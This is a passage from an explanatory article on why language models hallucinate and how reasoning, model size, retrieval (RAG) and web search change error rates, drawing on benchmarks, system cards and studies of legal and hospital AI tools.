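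Reasoning should therefore help most with what Kim and colleagues call semantic illusions, where the model has the knowledge but fails to use it. Bojie Li's comparison of 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning fits this. The average gain from reasoning was 2.3 points, about what a model 40% larger would gain on his scale. The benefit was greatest on questions of medium difficulty and disappeared on the rarest facts. Pairs ranged from a gain of 17.3 points to a loss of 11, and 12 of the 30 showed no improvement. He attributes the losses largely to reasoning models refusing more often.

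Reasoning can also add errors. A longer chain of steps contains more claims, and if an early one is wrong, later steps may build on it. Alansari and Luqman credit reasoning methods with improving logical coherence, but a coherent answer can still be wrong if it starts from an invented date.

Training may make matters worse, because rewarding finished, correct answers does little to teach a model to abstain when it lacks the answer. Yona and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which reasoning increased hallucinations or made models worse at abstaining. They think the models learn to complete a line of reasoning even when it leads to a wrong answer.

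The best-known example is from OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, the document reporting its tests of the two models. One test, PersonQA, asks questions about public figures. The hallucination rate was 16% for the earlier reasoning model o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. But o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1, 59% against 47%, because it made more claims overall, both right and wrong. The smaller o4-mini answered only 36% correctly, as expected of a model that can store fewer facts. These results show that a newer and generally more capable model can make more things up. They don't show that reasoning caused the increase, because all three models reason before they answer.

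### What developers report now

Later OpenAI models have done better on ordinary requests. Aigazine reports figures from the GPT-5.2 system card, for which another AI model graded responses to prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

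These rates are low, and they are probably closer to everyday experience than results from tests full of obscure questions. But GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures. Aigazine describes GPT-5.2's improvement over GPT-5.1 as "roughly 30 to 40 percent". Compared with GPT-5, GPT-5.2 cut incorrect claims by about 27% and responses with a major error by about 21%. About one GPT-5.2 response in seventeen still contained a major error.

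Anthropic's models also show a large gain in recall. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives it 70.2% on SimpleQA Verified, compared with the 45% that Storchan gives for GPT-5.4. On a deliberately hard set of multilingual questions, the same model was wrong on only 12.1%, the lowest rate in the comparison, and answered "unsure" to 55.2%. It therefore got at most a third of the questions right, and more than a quarter of the answers it attempted were wrong.

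More recent models have not always improved. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without tools. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower. OpenAI had reported much the same trade-off for o3 a year and a half earlier. Price also matters. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article from August 2026, describes Claude Opus 5 as more prone to hallucination than the more expensive Claude Fable 5.

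Developers choose which tests to publish, and they usually change a model's size, training data and willingness to abstain at once. Their figures are good evidence of how a product behaves, but weak evidence that scale explains that behavior.

### Reasoning about information the model can see

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models accurately answer questions about a situation described in their input, whereas factual quizzes mostly test memory. It uses small worlds in which software keeps a complete record of what is true and controls how much of it the model sees. Any answer that contradicts the record counts as a hallucination, a broad definition that includes simple mistakes in reasoning.

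The benchmark has 839 questions about rooms on a grid, some with fires and floods; 350 about chess positions; and 529 about records of an AI agent working on software tasks by typing commands in a terminal. Some questions ask about something in plain view, and some ask what will happen next. Others lack the information needed to answer them, so the right answer is "cannot determine".

Leading models rarely misread what was in front of them. GPT-5.5 was wrong on just 0.4% of such questions in the grid world, but on 25.3% of those about cause and effect. The effect of reasoning varied enormously, as these error rates show:

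| Questions | Model | No reasoning | Medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, all | GPT-5.5 | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| Terminal, all | GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 5.9% |
| Terminal, uncertainty | GPT-5.5 | 19.2% | 23.1% |
| Grid, all | GPT-5.5 | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Grid, cause and effect | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.7% | 24.0% |

Working through moves one at a time helps in chess, so a large gain is unsurprising. But part of it may come from the test's limits, since models generally had 256 tokens for an answer and reasoning models had another 16,000 for thinking. In the terminal tests, which are more relevant to everyday work, reasoning removed more than half of GPT-5.5's errors. But at medium effort the model became slightly worse at recognising when it lacked the information to answer. Its error rate on this fell to 15.7% at high effort, then rose to 21.4% at the highest setting.

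With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved steadily in the terminal but got worse on cause and effect in the grid world, where its error rate reached 27.1% at maximum effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that predicting events gives a model more opportunities to invent intermediate states, whereas it can answer a question about something in view by reading carefully. In one level, Claude Opus 4.6 made more errors when the room contained an accurate notice board (42.0%) than when it did not (28.4%).

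GPT-5.5 had a lower error rate than the older o3 on the full grid-world test (5.0% against 6.8%), on chess (0.3% against 2.0%) and in the terminal (5.9% against 10.2%). On the benchmark's "hard subset", o3 had the lowest error rate, 15.5%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 17.1%. Liu and colleagues built this subset from the 12 grid-world settings in which at least five of the tested models had error rates of 20% or more. Because the settings were selected for difficulty, the subset is a poor guide to typical performance, and a small lead on 12 settings is weak evidence that o3 is more reliable.

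### What scale alone buys

Bojie Li's trend implies that a company replacing a model that scores 60% with one ten times larger could expect about 76% on the same mix of questions. Another 16 points would require a model a hundred times the original size. Most of the gain would be on moderately obscure facts, because small models already get the common ones right and even the largest miss many of the rarest. The larger model may be well worth paying for in a general assistant, but it would be a poor investment for a service that mostly answers questions about very obscure subjects, such as small-town bridges.

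A larger model with more time to reason also makes better use of the information in its input, as the terminal results show. Neither greater size nor more reasoning guarantees that the model will decline to answer when it should. Whether it does depends heavily on how developers train it and how many unanswered questions they think customers will accept.

Scale cannot supply a fact that was never in the training text. A company's new refund policy and a patient's latest blood test are missing from the weights of even the largest model, and reasoning will not recover them. The model can answer questions about them reliably only if someone gives it the relevant document.

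## Retrieval from a document collection

A shop could paste its refund policy into every request it sends to a model, but not thousands of manuals, contracts and emails. A RAG system therefore selects a few passages for each question, and the quality of the answer depends on that selection as well as on the model.

### From document to answer

Suppose a customer asks whether she can return headphones she bought in a sale. One sentence of the shop's policy allows returns within 30 days, but the next excludes sale items.

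Long before she asks, software splits the shop's documents into passages, often a few hundred words each. A badly placed split can separate a rule from its exception. If the 30-day rule ends one passage and the exclusion begins the next, the first passage alone supports the wrong answer. Tables have a similar problem, because a row of figures means little without its column headings. When Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) split large tables for their tests of RAG in *Sufficient Context*, they repeated the headings in every piece.

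An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages on similar subjects get similar vectors, but the vectors lose some detail. "Sale items are returnable" may get a vector very close to that of "sale items are not returnable", since the sentences differ by one word.

When the question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the software finds the passages with the closest vectors. If the software keeps only the top 50 passages and the exclusion ranks 60th, the later steps never receive it. Many systems add a keyword search, which scores passages by the words they share with the question. Keyword search is good at finding an exact product code, but it can miss a rule about "discounted goods" when the customer writes "sale".

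A second model, the reranker, reads the question alongside each passage on the shortlist and reorders the passages to put the most useful ones first. It may rank a passage that is only on the right subject, such as an advertisement for the summer sale, above one that answers the question.

The software adds the top passages to the model's input until it reaches a token limit. Near-duplicates can use up the space, so five copies of the 30-day rule from different pages of the shop's website might leave no room for the exclusion.

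Finally, the model writes an answer and cites its sources. Even with both sentences in its input, it may apply the rule and overlook the exception. It may also give the right answer but cite the page with the 30-day rule, which doesn't cover sale items.

### How the errors add up

Suppose the search finds the right passage for 90% of questions, the selection step keeps that passage 90% of the time, and the model uses it correctly 95% of the time. If these steps succeed or fail independently, and the model can't answer without the passage, it gets 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 77%, of the questions right. A perfect search would raise this only to about 86%. If all three steps worked 99% of the time, the model would get about 97% right.

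The figure is lower for questions that need several passages. It falls to about 62% if an answer depends on two passages that the system must find and select separately.

Both assumptions can make the estimate too low. Hard questions often lead to failures at several steps, so the failures may overlap. If each rate applied to the full set of questions and the failures overlapped completely, 90% of answers would be right. The model may also answer some questions correctly from its training.

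### What a single vector can represent

The number of dimensions in a vector (how many numbers it contains) limits what a search can return. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves that with too few dimensions, some combinations of documents can never be the top results, whatever the question.

A two-dimensional example shows why. Documents A, B, C and D lie around a circle in that order. A question is another point on the circle, and the search returns the two documents nearest to it. Those two are always neighbours, so the search can return A and B but never A and C. A user who needs A and C can't get them as the top two results by rewording the question.

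The general result covers *n* documents and questions with *k* relevant documents each. Every vector has length 1, and the score for a question and a document runs from −1 to 1. Suppose that for every possible set of *k* documents, some question gives all of them scores at least 2γ higher than any other document's. The number of dimensions *d* must then satisfy

*d* ≥ log C(*n*, *k*) / log(1 + 1/γ)

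where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* documents from *n*. The proof starts from the fact that two questions with different sets of relevant documents must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the questions therefore don't overlap. All these balls must fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ, and with few dimensions there is room for only a limited number of them.

With γ at 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical, a collection of a million documents needs at least 12 dimensions for sets of two, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Most web-scale search systems use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research models use about 4,096. The headphones question needs only two passages, so the proven limit doesn't affect it. The limit could matter to a lawyer who wants every contract with a certain clause, if hundreds of contracts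 contain it.

The formula gives only a minimum. To see how many dimensions a search needs in the best case, Weller and colleagues had an optimiser position the vectors to fit the test answers as well as possible, without requiring them to represent any text. The formula requires at least 4 dimensions to retrieve every possible pair from 100 documents, but the optimiser needed more than 18. Extrapolating from small collections, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions could handle every pair from about 4 million documents, and 4,096 dimensions could do so for about 250 million.

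They then built LIMIT, a test in ordinary language. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things an invented person likes, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?" Each question has two relevant documents, all drawn from a group of 46. That group has 1,035 possible pairs, so the questions cover nearly every pair. Leading single-vector models struggled to find even 20% of the relevant documents in their top 100 results. When the models searched only those 46 documents, even the best one placed fewer than 60% of the relevant documents in its top two.

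The dimension limit alone can't explain results this poor. The optimiser needed only 12 dimensions for the 46 documents, while the tested models have between 1,024 and 4,096. Scores did rise with the number of dimensions, but Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the models probably have other weaknesses. Training one model on similar questions barely helped. LIMIT is strong evidence that current embedding models handle arbitrary combinations badly, but weaker evidence that a shortage of dimensions is the main reason.

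Other kinds of search do much better. BM25, a standard keyword formula, came close to a perfect score on LIMIT, although its score on the 46-document version fell by more than 89% when synonyms replaced the original words. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model used as a reranker, answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given them at once along with all 46 documents. A system can combine these methods, using keyword and vector search to make a shortlist and a language model to rerank it, but the reranker cannot recover a document that both searches missed.

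### Answers without enough evidence

If the search misses the exclusion for sale items, the model should decline to answer whether the headphones are returnable. Joren and colleagues tested how often models decline in such cases. They call a context *sufficient* if it contains enough information, true or false, to support a definite, plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question "Which country does Ali live in?", because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

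Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and texts by hand and found the text insufficient in 45% of them. The table shows how three leading models of 2024 responded.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Declined | Wrong | Insufficient: right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
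| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |

Better search could not have prevented the wrong answers to questions with sufficient text. With insufficient text, the models declined most often, but Gemini and Claude still gave wrong answers to more than a third of the questions. Only 52 questions had insufficient text, so each answer changes a rate by about two percentage points. Joren and colleagues count every wrong answer as a hallucination, even if the text supports it, so some of these errors would be grounded but false under the definition used here.

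In the earlier example, 19 out of 100 questions reach the model without the right passage. At the rates in the table, Gemini 1.5 Pro would answer about eight of those 19 wrongly, and GPT-4o about three.

Retrieval also made models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Much of this change is desirable, since the text often supplied the answer. But the models also answered many questions that the text did not contain enough information to answer.

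A system that declined whenever its text was insufficient would discard many correct answers. On three larger sets of questions, leading models were right 35–62% of the time despite insufficient text. Sometimes the missing fact was in their training data, and sometimes they guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question. Joren and colleagues instead combined a smaller model's check of whether the text was sufficient with the main model's estimate of its chances of being right. The system declined when the combined score was too low. This raised the share of correct answers among the questions it attempted by 2–10%.

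The researchers tried to train a small Mistral model to abstain by fine-tuning it on 2,000 examples, replacing 400 of the answers with "I don't know" where the text was insufficient. On one set of questions that required several facts, the model then declined to answer 2.2% of them, down from 11.8%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 59% to 75%. Newer or larger models may respond better, but the result shows that training on examples of abstention doesn't always work.

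### When a document contradicts the model

Retrieved text can also be sufficient to answer a question but conflict with what the model learned in training. If a shop changed its refund policy last week, the new document should override what the model learned, but the model's training may be the safer guide when a medical leaflet contains a misprinted dose.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested how models respond when a document contradicts their own answer, using more than 1,200 questions on six subjects, including drug doses and Olympic records. Wu, Wu and Zou paired each question with a relevant document and altered the answer in it, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. The six models tested, including GPT-4o, replaced their own correct answer with the document's wrong one more than 60% of the time. The models did so less often when the altered answer was far from the truth,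 and more often when they had been unsure of their original answer.

A model is therefore most likely to repeat a document's errors when they are slight. It might reject a dose a hundred times too high but accept one that is 50% too high, which a reader is also less likely to notice. Training a model to follow its documents more closely would help with the new refund policy but make the misprinted leaflet more dangerous. It is better to record each document's date and authority, which gives the system some basis for choosing between sources.

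### Tests of legal research tools

Legal research should suit RAG, because the law is written down and publishers have spent decades indexing it. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations for its AI product. Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content from Westlaw, its legal database.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), a team based mainly at Stanford, tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* They preregistered their plan and put more than 200 questions to three commercial tools and to GPT-4 without a legal database. The questions included ordinary research problems, disputes that depended on a particular place or date, simple facts about cases, and questions with a false premise. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

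By this measure, Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, and GPT-4 on 43%. Retrieval seems to have helped, although the products also differed from GPT-4 in other ways. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%, which helps explain its fairly low hallucination rate.

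Some of the failures began with real documents. In one answer, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The older case is real and on the right subject, so a search based on similarity alone is unlikely to exclude it. A lawyer would also check whether a later decision had overruled it.

Both companies objected. LexisNexis said that its promise covered the links to cited documents, not the accuracy of every answer. Thomson Reuters complained that the first version of the study had tested Ask Practical Law AI, which it did not intend for general case-law research. The researchers had been unable to get access to the Westlaw tool. When they later added it, it had the highest hallucination rate of the three. Thomson Reuters said its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions customers ask. That could be true,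 since Magesh and colleagues deliberately included hard and misleading questions, but outsiders could not check the company's tests in the same way.

The study tested products from 2024, so its rates may not apply to current versions. A later experiment, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025), had more encouraging results. Law students who used Vincent AI, a legal RAG tool, produced about as many hallucinations as students who used no AI. But the Vincent AI users could correct the tool's mistakes before handing in their work, whereas Magesh and colleagues judged the tools' answers directly.

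### Tests on hospital records

A hospital patient's record may contain hundreds of notes, many of them repetitive. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues (2026) evaluated Epic IP Insights, a tool built into hospital record software, in a seven-hospital system. The tool produced 706 summaries during 445 patient encounters and used an average of 5.8% of the available notes, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), a summary of their preprint.

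That share is not necessarily too low, because selection is meant to leave out notes that add nothing. Whether the tool chose the right notes matters more, and there is some reason to doubt that it did. When the tool regenerated a summary, the new version had the same meaning as the first in only 37.9% of 385 pairs, so the information a doctor received depended at least some of the time on which version appeared.

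The researchers also built an automated detector that split summaries into small factual claims and looked for hallucinations. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims in 671 summaries, or roughly seven of the about 60 claims in an average summary.

The figure's two decimal places overstate its precision. The researchers developed the detector on 30 summaries and validated it on only five, where it agreed with physicians on about 97% of 295 claims. If all the disagreements were false alarms and the same pattern held elsewhere, the true rate would be closer to 9%. The detector may also have missed some errors. Yesil Science calls nearly one in eight claims "fabricated", which treats every flag as correct and rounds up, since the flagged rate is closer to one in nine.

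A Stanford pilot produced far fewer reported hallucinations. For ten weeks from August 2025, 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received AI-generated discharge summaries every morning, which they were free to ignore (Stanford, 2026). The tool worked in several steps, with cross-checks and citations. Reviewers rated 100 summaries and found hallucinations in 2%, inaccuracies in 20% and important omissions in 25%, TechTarget reports. The 2% is a share of summaries, whereas the 11.79% is a share of claims, so the gap is wider than it looks. But the reviewers counted inaccuracies separately, and another study might have called some of them hallucinations.

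Retrieval carries a particular risk of omissions because a summary cannot include a fact from a note that the model never received. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, a pilot study of GPT-4o with RAG, clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of cases and found the summary insufficiently thorough in 45%. Omissions are not hallucinations, so checking the summary's claims against their sources would not reveal them. A doctor can find them only by reading the rest of the record, which the tool was meant to make unnecessary.

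Doctors also make mistakes, and comparisons of their summaries with AI summaries have had mixed results. At Stony Brook University, reviewers preferred the AI version for 95% of 60 hospital stays and rated it more accurate overall, according to UA.News' *Doctors chose AI discharge summaries in 95% of cases*. At NYU Langone Health, attending physicians found more inaccuracies in summaries that began as AI drafts, even though residents had edited a smaller share of the AI text. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports a concern that polished writing led the residents to overlook mistakes.

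### What careful engineering removes

Better selection of passages can reduce errors from missing or repeated evidence. *Self-Correcting RAG* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that groups near-duplicate passages, allows at most one from each group into the input, and searches for the combination with the greatest total value within the token limit. In the headphones example, this would remove four of the five copies of the 30-day rule, leaving room for the exclusion. Across six sets of questions, the method placed an average of 72.0% of the relevant passages in the top five, compared with 63.3% for a standard method that also tries to avoid repetition.

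The answers improved much less. Xu and colleagues also generated several possible answers and used a second model to penalise statements that the passages contradicted, but the full system's answers exactly matched the answer key only 37.1% of the time on average. Exact matching is a harsh test, which would reject "Jerry Buss" if the key had "Gerald Hatten Buss", and the system used a small model with 7 billion parameters. On questions that combine several facts, it still raised the previous best result from 18.2% to 22.7%. On simpler questions about obscure subjects, an older method did better.

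Checking an answer after the model has written it addresses a different kind of error. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small model first answers from memory. If the model's confidence is too low, the system searches trusted sources, then the wider web, and discards irrelevant documents. It splits the new answer into claims and compares each one with the evidence. If the evidence is still too weak after every search, the system returns an apology instead of an answer.

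They tested it on 650 questions, with a larger model as the judge. On questions about who held a position at a given time, the judge chose the system's answer over the small model's unaided answer in 83.7% of cases. Groundedness scores for factual answers ranged from 78.8% to 86.4%, so the checks did not catch every unsupported claim.

The system also kept giving confident answers to questions with false premises. Magesh and colleagues had found the same problem when they asked Ask Practical Law AI why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the case that legalised same-sex marriage across the United States. She had joined the majority, so there was no dissent for a better search to find, but the tool accepted the premise and added more false information. Haque and colleagues suggest checking, before the search, whether the question can be answered.

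## Web search and citations

A RAG system like the headphone shop's runs a search for every question. A model with a web search tool chooses whether to search, what to search for, which pages to open and when to stop. The web gives it access to far more information than any company's own documents, but the model can get each of those choices wrong.

### How a model uses a search tool

Suppose a user asks when the small-town bridge opened. The model can answer immediately or write a search request in a format the surrounding software recognises. If it writes a request, the software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, usually as a list of titles, web addresses and short extracts. The model can then open a page, search again with different words, or answer.

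The system might skip the search and write "1931" from memory. It might leave the town's name out of its query and read about a different bridge. It might take 1938 from an extract without opening the page, which would have shown that the bridge was repaired that year. Or it might stop at a tourist website that gives 1931, although the council's records give 1934.

A pipeline that always searches can't make the first of these mistakes, but searching every time is slow and expensive. It can also make answers worse, because the models that Wu, Wu and Zou tested often dropped a correct answer when a document contradicted it.

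Yona and colleagues argue that a model needs to recognise its own uncertainty to use a search tool well. Otherwise it will search too often or too rarely, and it will have no good basis for choosing between its memory and a page that contradicts it. They cite two 2025 papers as evidence that current search agents, which are models that work through a task by repeatedly searching and opening pages, overuse their tools.

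Suppose a model would get 30 out of 100 questions wrong from memory. It is unsure about 20 of those, so it looks them up and corrects 18. That leaves 12 errors, including 10 answers the model was sure about and never looked up. Even a perfect search engine would only reduce the total to 10. If the model searched for every question with the same success rate, only 3 of the original 30 errors would remain, although misleading pages might lead it to change some of the 70 answers it already had right.

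Deciding whether to search is hardest when a model has learned only a little about a subject. Fan and colleagues included questions about obscure but real artworks and research papers, and about invented ones, in an experiment with 350 short questions. Models were more likely to decline the questions about invented works and to make up answers about the real ones. The researchers suggest that the training text contains nothing consistent about an invented title, but often contains just enough about an obscure real one to make a guess worthwhile. A model that searched only when a name looked unfamiliar would therefore skip some of the searches it most needed.

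### Searches that miss the right page

*CocoonBench* (2026) tests search agents on questions that require evidence from web pages in several languages. An agent given a question in English might need to consult pages in Polish and then Japanese. Of the errors that fit one of the benchmark's categories, 65.7% occurred because the agent did not consult pages in all the languages it needed.

Staying in one language accounted for just 5.8% of errors. In another 22.2%, the agent switched to a language that didn't help with the question. In the largest group, 37.8%, the agent used some of the necessary languages but stopped before covering them all. Only 1.9% of errors came after strong evidence for the answer had appeared. In one type of late error, the evidence was in the search results but the agent never opened the page.

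These results suggest that when a question has one definite answer, agents usually make good use of the evidence they find. Their main problem is that they stop searching too early. More searching might fix many of these errors, which would support the engineering argument, but an agent can't easily tell whether a page it hasn't seen would change its answer.

Chatbots fail in similar ways when asked about the news, according to *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026). *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article that appears to summarise the same study, describes two weeks of daily tests in February 2026. Each day Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions from BBC reports in each of six languages, for a total of 2,100. The researchers put them to six models with web search, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

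In some errors, the model found a source on the right topic and read it correctly but answered a slightly different question. For example, it gave a figure for crude oil imports when the question was about total imports, and counted only men when the question was about all cricket participants. A citation would not necessarily expose such a mistake, because the page does contain the figure and the reader would also have to notice what it measures.

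In 38.8% of errors, the search failed to find the right information. The share was highest for Russian, at 48.8%. In that language, models often found a different story about the same person, organisation or subject and answered from that. Failures in Hindi often involved village-level incidents, local administration, or remarks by people whom English-language media rarely cover. Obscure facts are therefore hard for models to find by searching, as well as hard to recall from training. A model that can look up a fact doesn't need to have seen it a hundred times in training, but somebody must have published the fact, and the search must rank that page above many similar ones.

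### A test that reads the sources

Multiple-choice questions can't show whether a long answer's citations support it. *HALLUHARD*, which Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, tests this directly. It has 950 opening questions in four fields:

| Field | Questions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 250 | Questions from Magesh and colleagues' study, plus 50 modelled on past California bar exams |
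| Research | 250 | Abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half with 5–30 citations and half with more than 1,000 |
| Medical guidelines | 250 | Guidelines available before 2023, such as those of NICE, a British health body |
| Programming | 200 | Requests for code in Python, Scala, R or Elixir |

After each of the first two answers, another language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. In law, research and medicine, the instructions require a citation for every factual claim. To save money, the researchers used 100 opening questions from each of these fields and checked up to five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per model in each field.

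Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the researchers ran all 200 conversations and checked whether the code installed, imported or called something that does not exist. For example, the code might call "read_jsonl" from pandas, a widely used Python library that has no such function. An answer with even one such invention counts as a hallucination.

For the other fields, an automated judge built on GPT-5-mini looks for each cited source on the web. It can download full pages and PDFs, and it selects up to about 1,500 words of relevant text from them. It then decides whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If it doesn't have enough evidence, it searches again, up to five times in total.

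Fan and colleagues compared the judge with the two postgraduates who had checked about 120 research claims by hand. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of reference verdicts and 87.9% of content verdicts, while the postgraduates agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%. An older automated checker, which reads only search extracts, matched the consensus on 81.8% of content verdicts. The comparison covered only ten answers from one field, so small differences between models in the main results deserve little weight.

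Under the judge's strict rules, a citation fails if any stated detail is wrong, such as the year or page number, and a claim fails if its source supports only part of it. Some of these failures are much less serious than an invented case, because a lawyer could still find a real case that a model had cited with the wrong year. A model's statements that it is unsure or needs to check a source do not count as hallucinations.

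### What search fixed

The table shows hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search. Lower is better.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | With search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
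| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus's average rate and cut GPT-5.2-thinking's by almost a third. The largest gains were in research and medicine, where the models did worst without it.

Search did not help GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases or Opus on programming. Both rates rose slightly, by amounts small enough to be chance. But search reduced Opus's rate in law by about a quarter and halved GPT-5.2-thinking's rate in programming, so the fields themselves don't seem to be the obstacle. The benefit evidently depends partly on how each model uses its search tool.

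On research questions, search removed most of the false references but left many more unsupported claims:

| Model | Reference failures, no search | With search | Content failures, no search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |

Fan and colleagues think the difference between the two kinds of failure reflects how often information appears on the web. A paper's title appears in many bibliographies and web pages, but its detailed findings usually appear only in the full text. A model working from memory is therefore more likely to name a real paper than to report its findings correctly.

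Search makes references even easier to get right, because the model can often copy the title from the results. To get the content right, the model has to open the paper and find the relevant passage. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the tested models could not open directly from the links they retrieved. Such a model might cite a paper correctly without reading it and fill in the findings from memory.

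Claude also cited encyclopedias and similar reference works much more often, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. Fan and colleagues consider this difference the likely reason for the gap in content failures. If so, Claude's lower rate came partly from choosing sources that are easier to read. Reference works may suit a student who wants a general explanation, but a scientist writing a literature review needs the research papers.

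### Why a working link proves little

Checking what a source says takes more work than checking that it exists, which only requires matching its title, authors and date to a record. The checker has to find the right passage and compare it with the claim, including any conditions. A trial that found a drug helped men over 60 doesn't support the claim that the drug helps everyone, even though the paper is real and on the right subject. At the two postgraduates' pace, checking takes about five minutes per claim.

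Search extracts can mislead an automated checker too. The sentence that supports a claim may be in a table or footnote that the extract leaves out, so the checker rejects a true claim. An ambiguous extract can seem to confirm a false claim.

These difficulties matter more once a model has web search. Without it, 84.0% of Opus's research claims were hallucinations and 38.6% had a faulty reference, so checking only that each source existed would have caught nearly half of the bad claims. With search, the figures were 29.6% and 7.0%, and the same check would have caught fewer than a quarter. For GPT-5.2-thinking with search, it would have caught about one in eight.

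Readers therefore face fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors come with genuine links. Invented cases in court filings are embarrassing partly because the other side can easily find out that they don't exist. If a cited case is real but doesn't support the argument, the mistake can go unnoticed until someone reads the case. Bender expected this kind of mistake to remain as models improved.

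### Bigger models, more reasoning and longer conversations

*HALLUHARD* also allows a comparison of search and scaling on the same questions. Without search, average hallucination rates fell as models got larger, from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for the standard GPT-5. In the Claude 4.5 family, they fell from 79.5% for Haiku, the smallest model, to 65.6% for Sonnet and 60.0% for Opus. Moving from Haiku to Opus lowered the rate by about 20 percentage points, while giving Opus a search tool lowered it by about 30. For answers that need sources, search helped more than using a larger model.

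Reasoning had mixed effects. It lowered GPT-5's average from 71.8% to 64.8% and GPT-5.2's from 58.8% to 53.8%, but DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one (76.8% against 75.8%). More reasoning did not reliably bring further gains, as these rates on legal cases without search show:

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | not tested |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
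| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

One reason may be that models wrote longer, more detailed answers when they reasoned more, which gave them more citations to get wrong. GPT-5.2 cited 647 different references with no reasoning and 920 at high effort.

Hallucination rates in law, research and medicine also tended to rise over the three turns of a conversation. The model's input at each turn includes the whole conversation, so it can treat a false citation from an earlier answer as established. On research questions, models later repeated between about 4% and 20% of the wrong references in their first answers. Opus repeated the smallest share (10 of 256) and GPT-5.2 without reasoning the largest (34 of 166). Repetition may therefore explain only part of the rise, and the follow-up questions may have been harder.

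In programming, rates fell as the conversation went on. Conversations typically began with a request to build something and narrowed to fixing one function, which left less room for invention. Longer conversations are therefore not always riskier, but a user who spots a false citation might do better to start a new conversation than to continue with the error in the model's input.

### The case for search

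Most people ask a chatbot simple factual questions, such as when a bridge opened, rather than requesting a detailed answer with a source for every sentence. Search has made models very good at these simple questions. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking with web search reaches 95.1% on SimpleQA, whereas gpt-5-thinking-mini scored 22% without it. Even GPT-4o Search Preview, an older model, reaches 90%. Since about 3% of SimpleQA's questions or answers are estimated to be faulty, there is little room for improvement. This is probably the engineering argument's clearest success, because giving the model a tool to find facts it lacked eliminated most of the errors.

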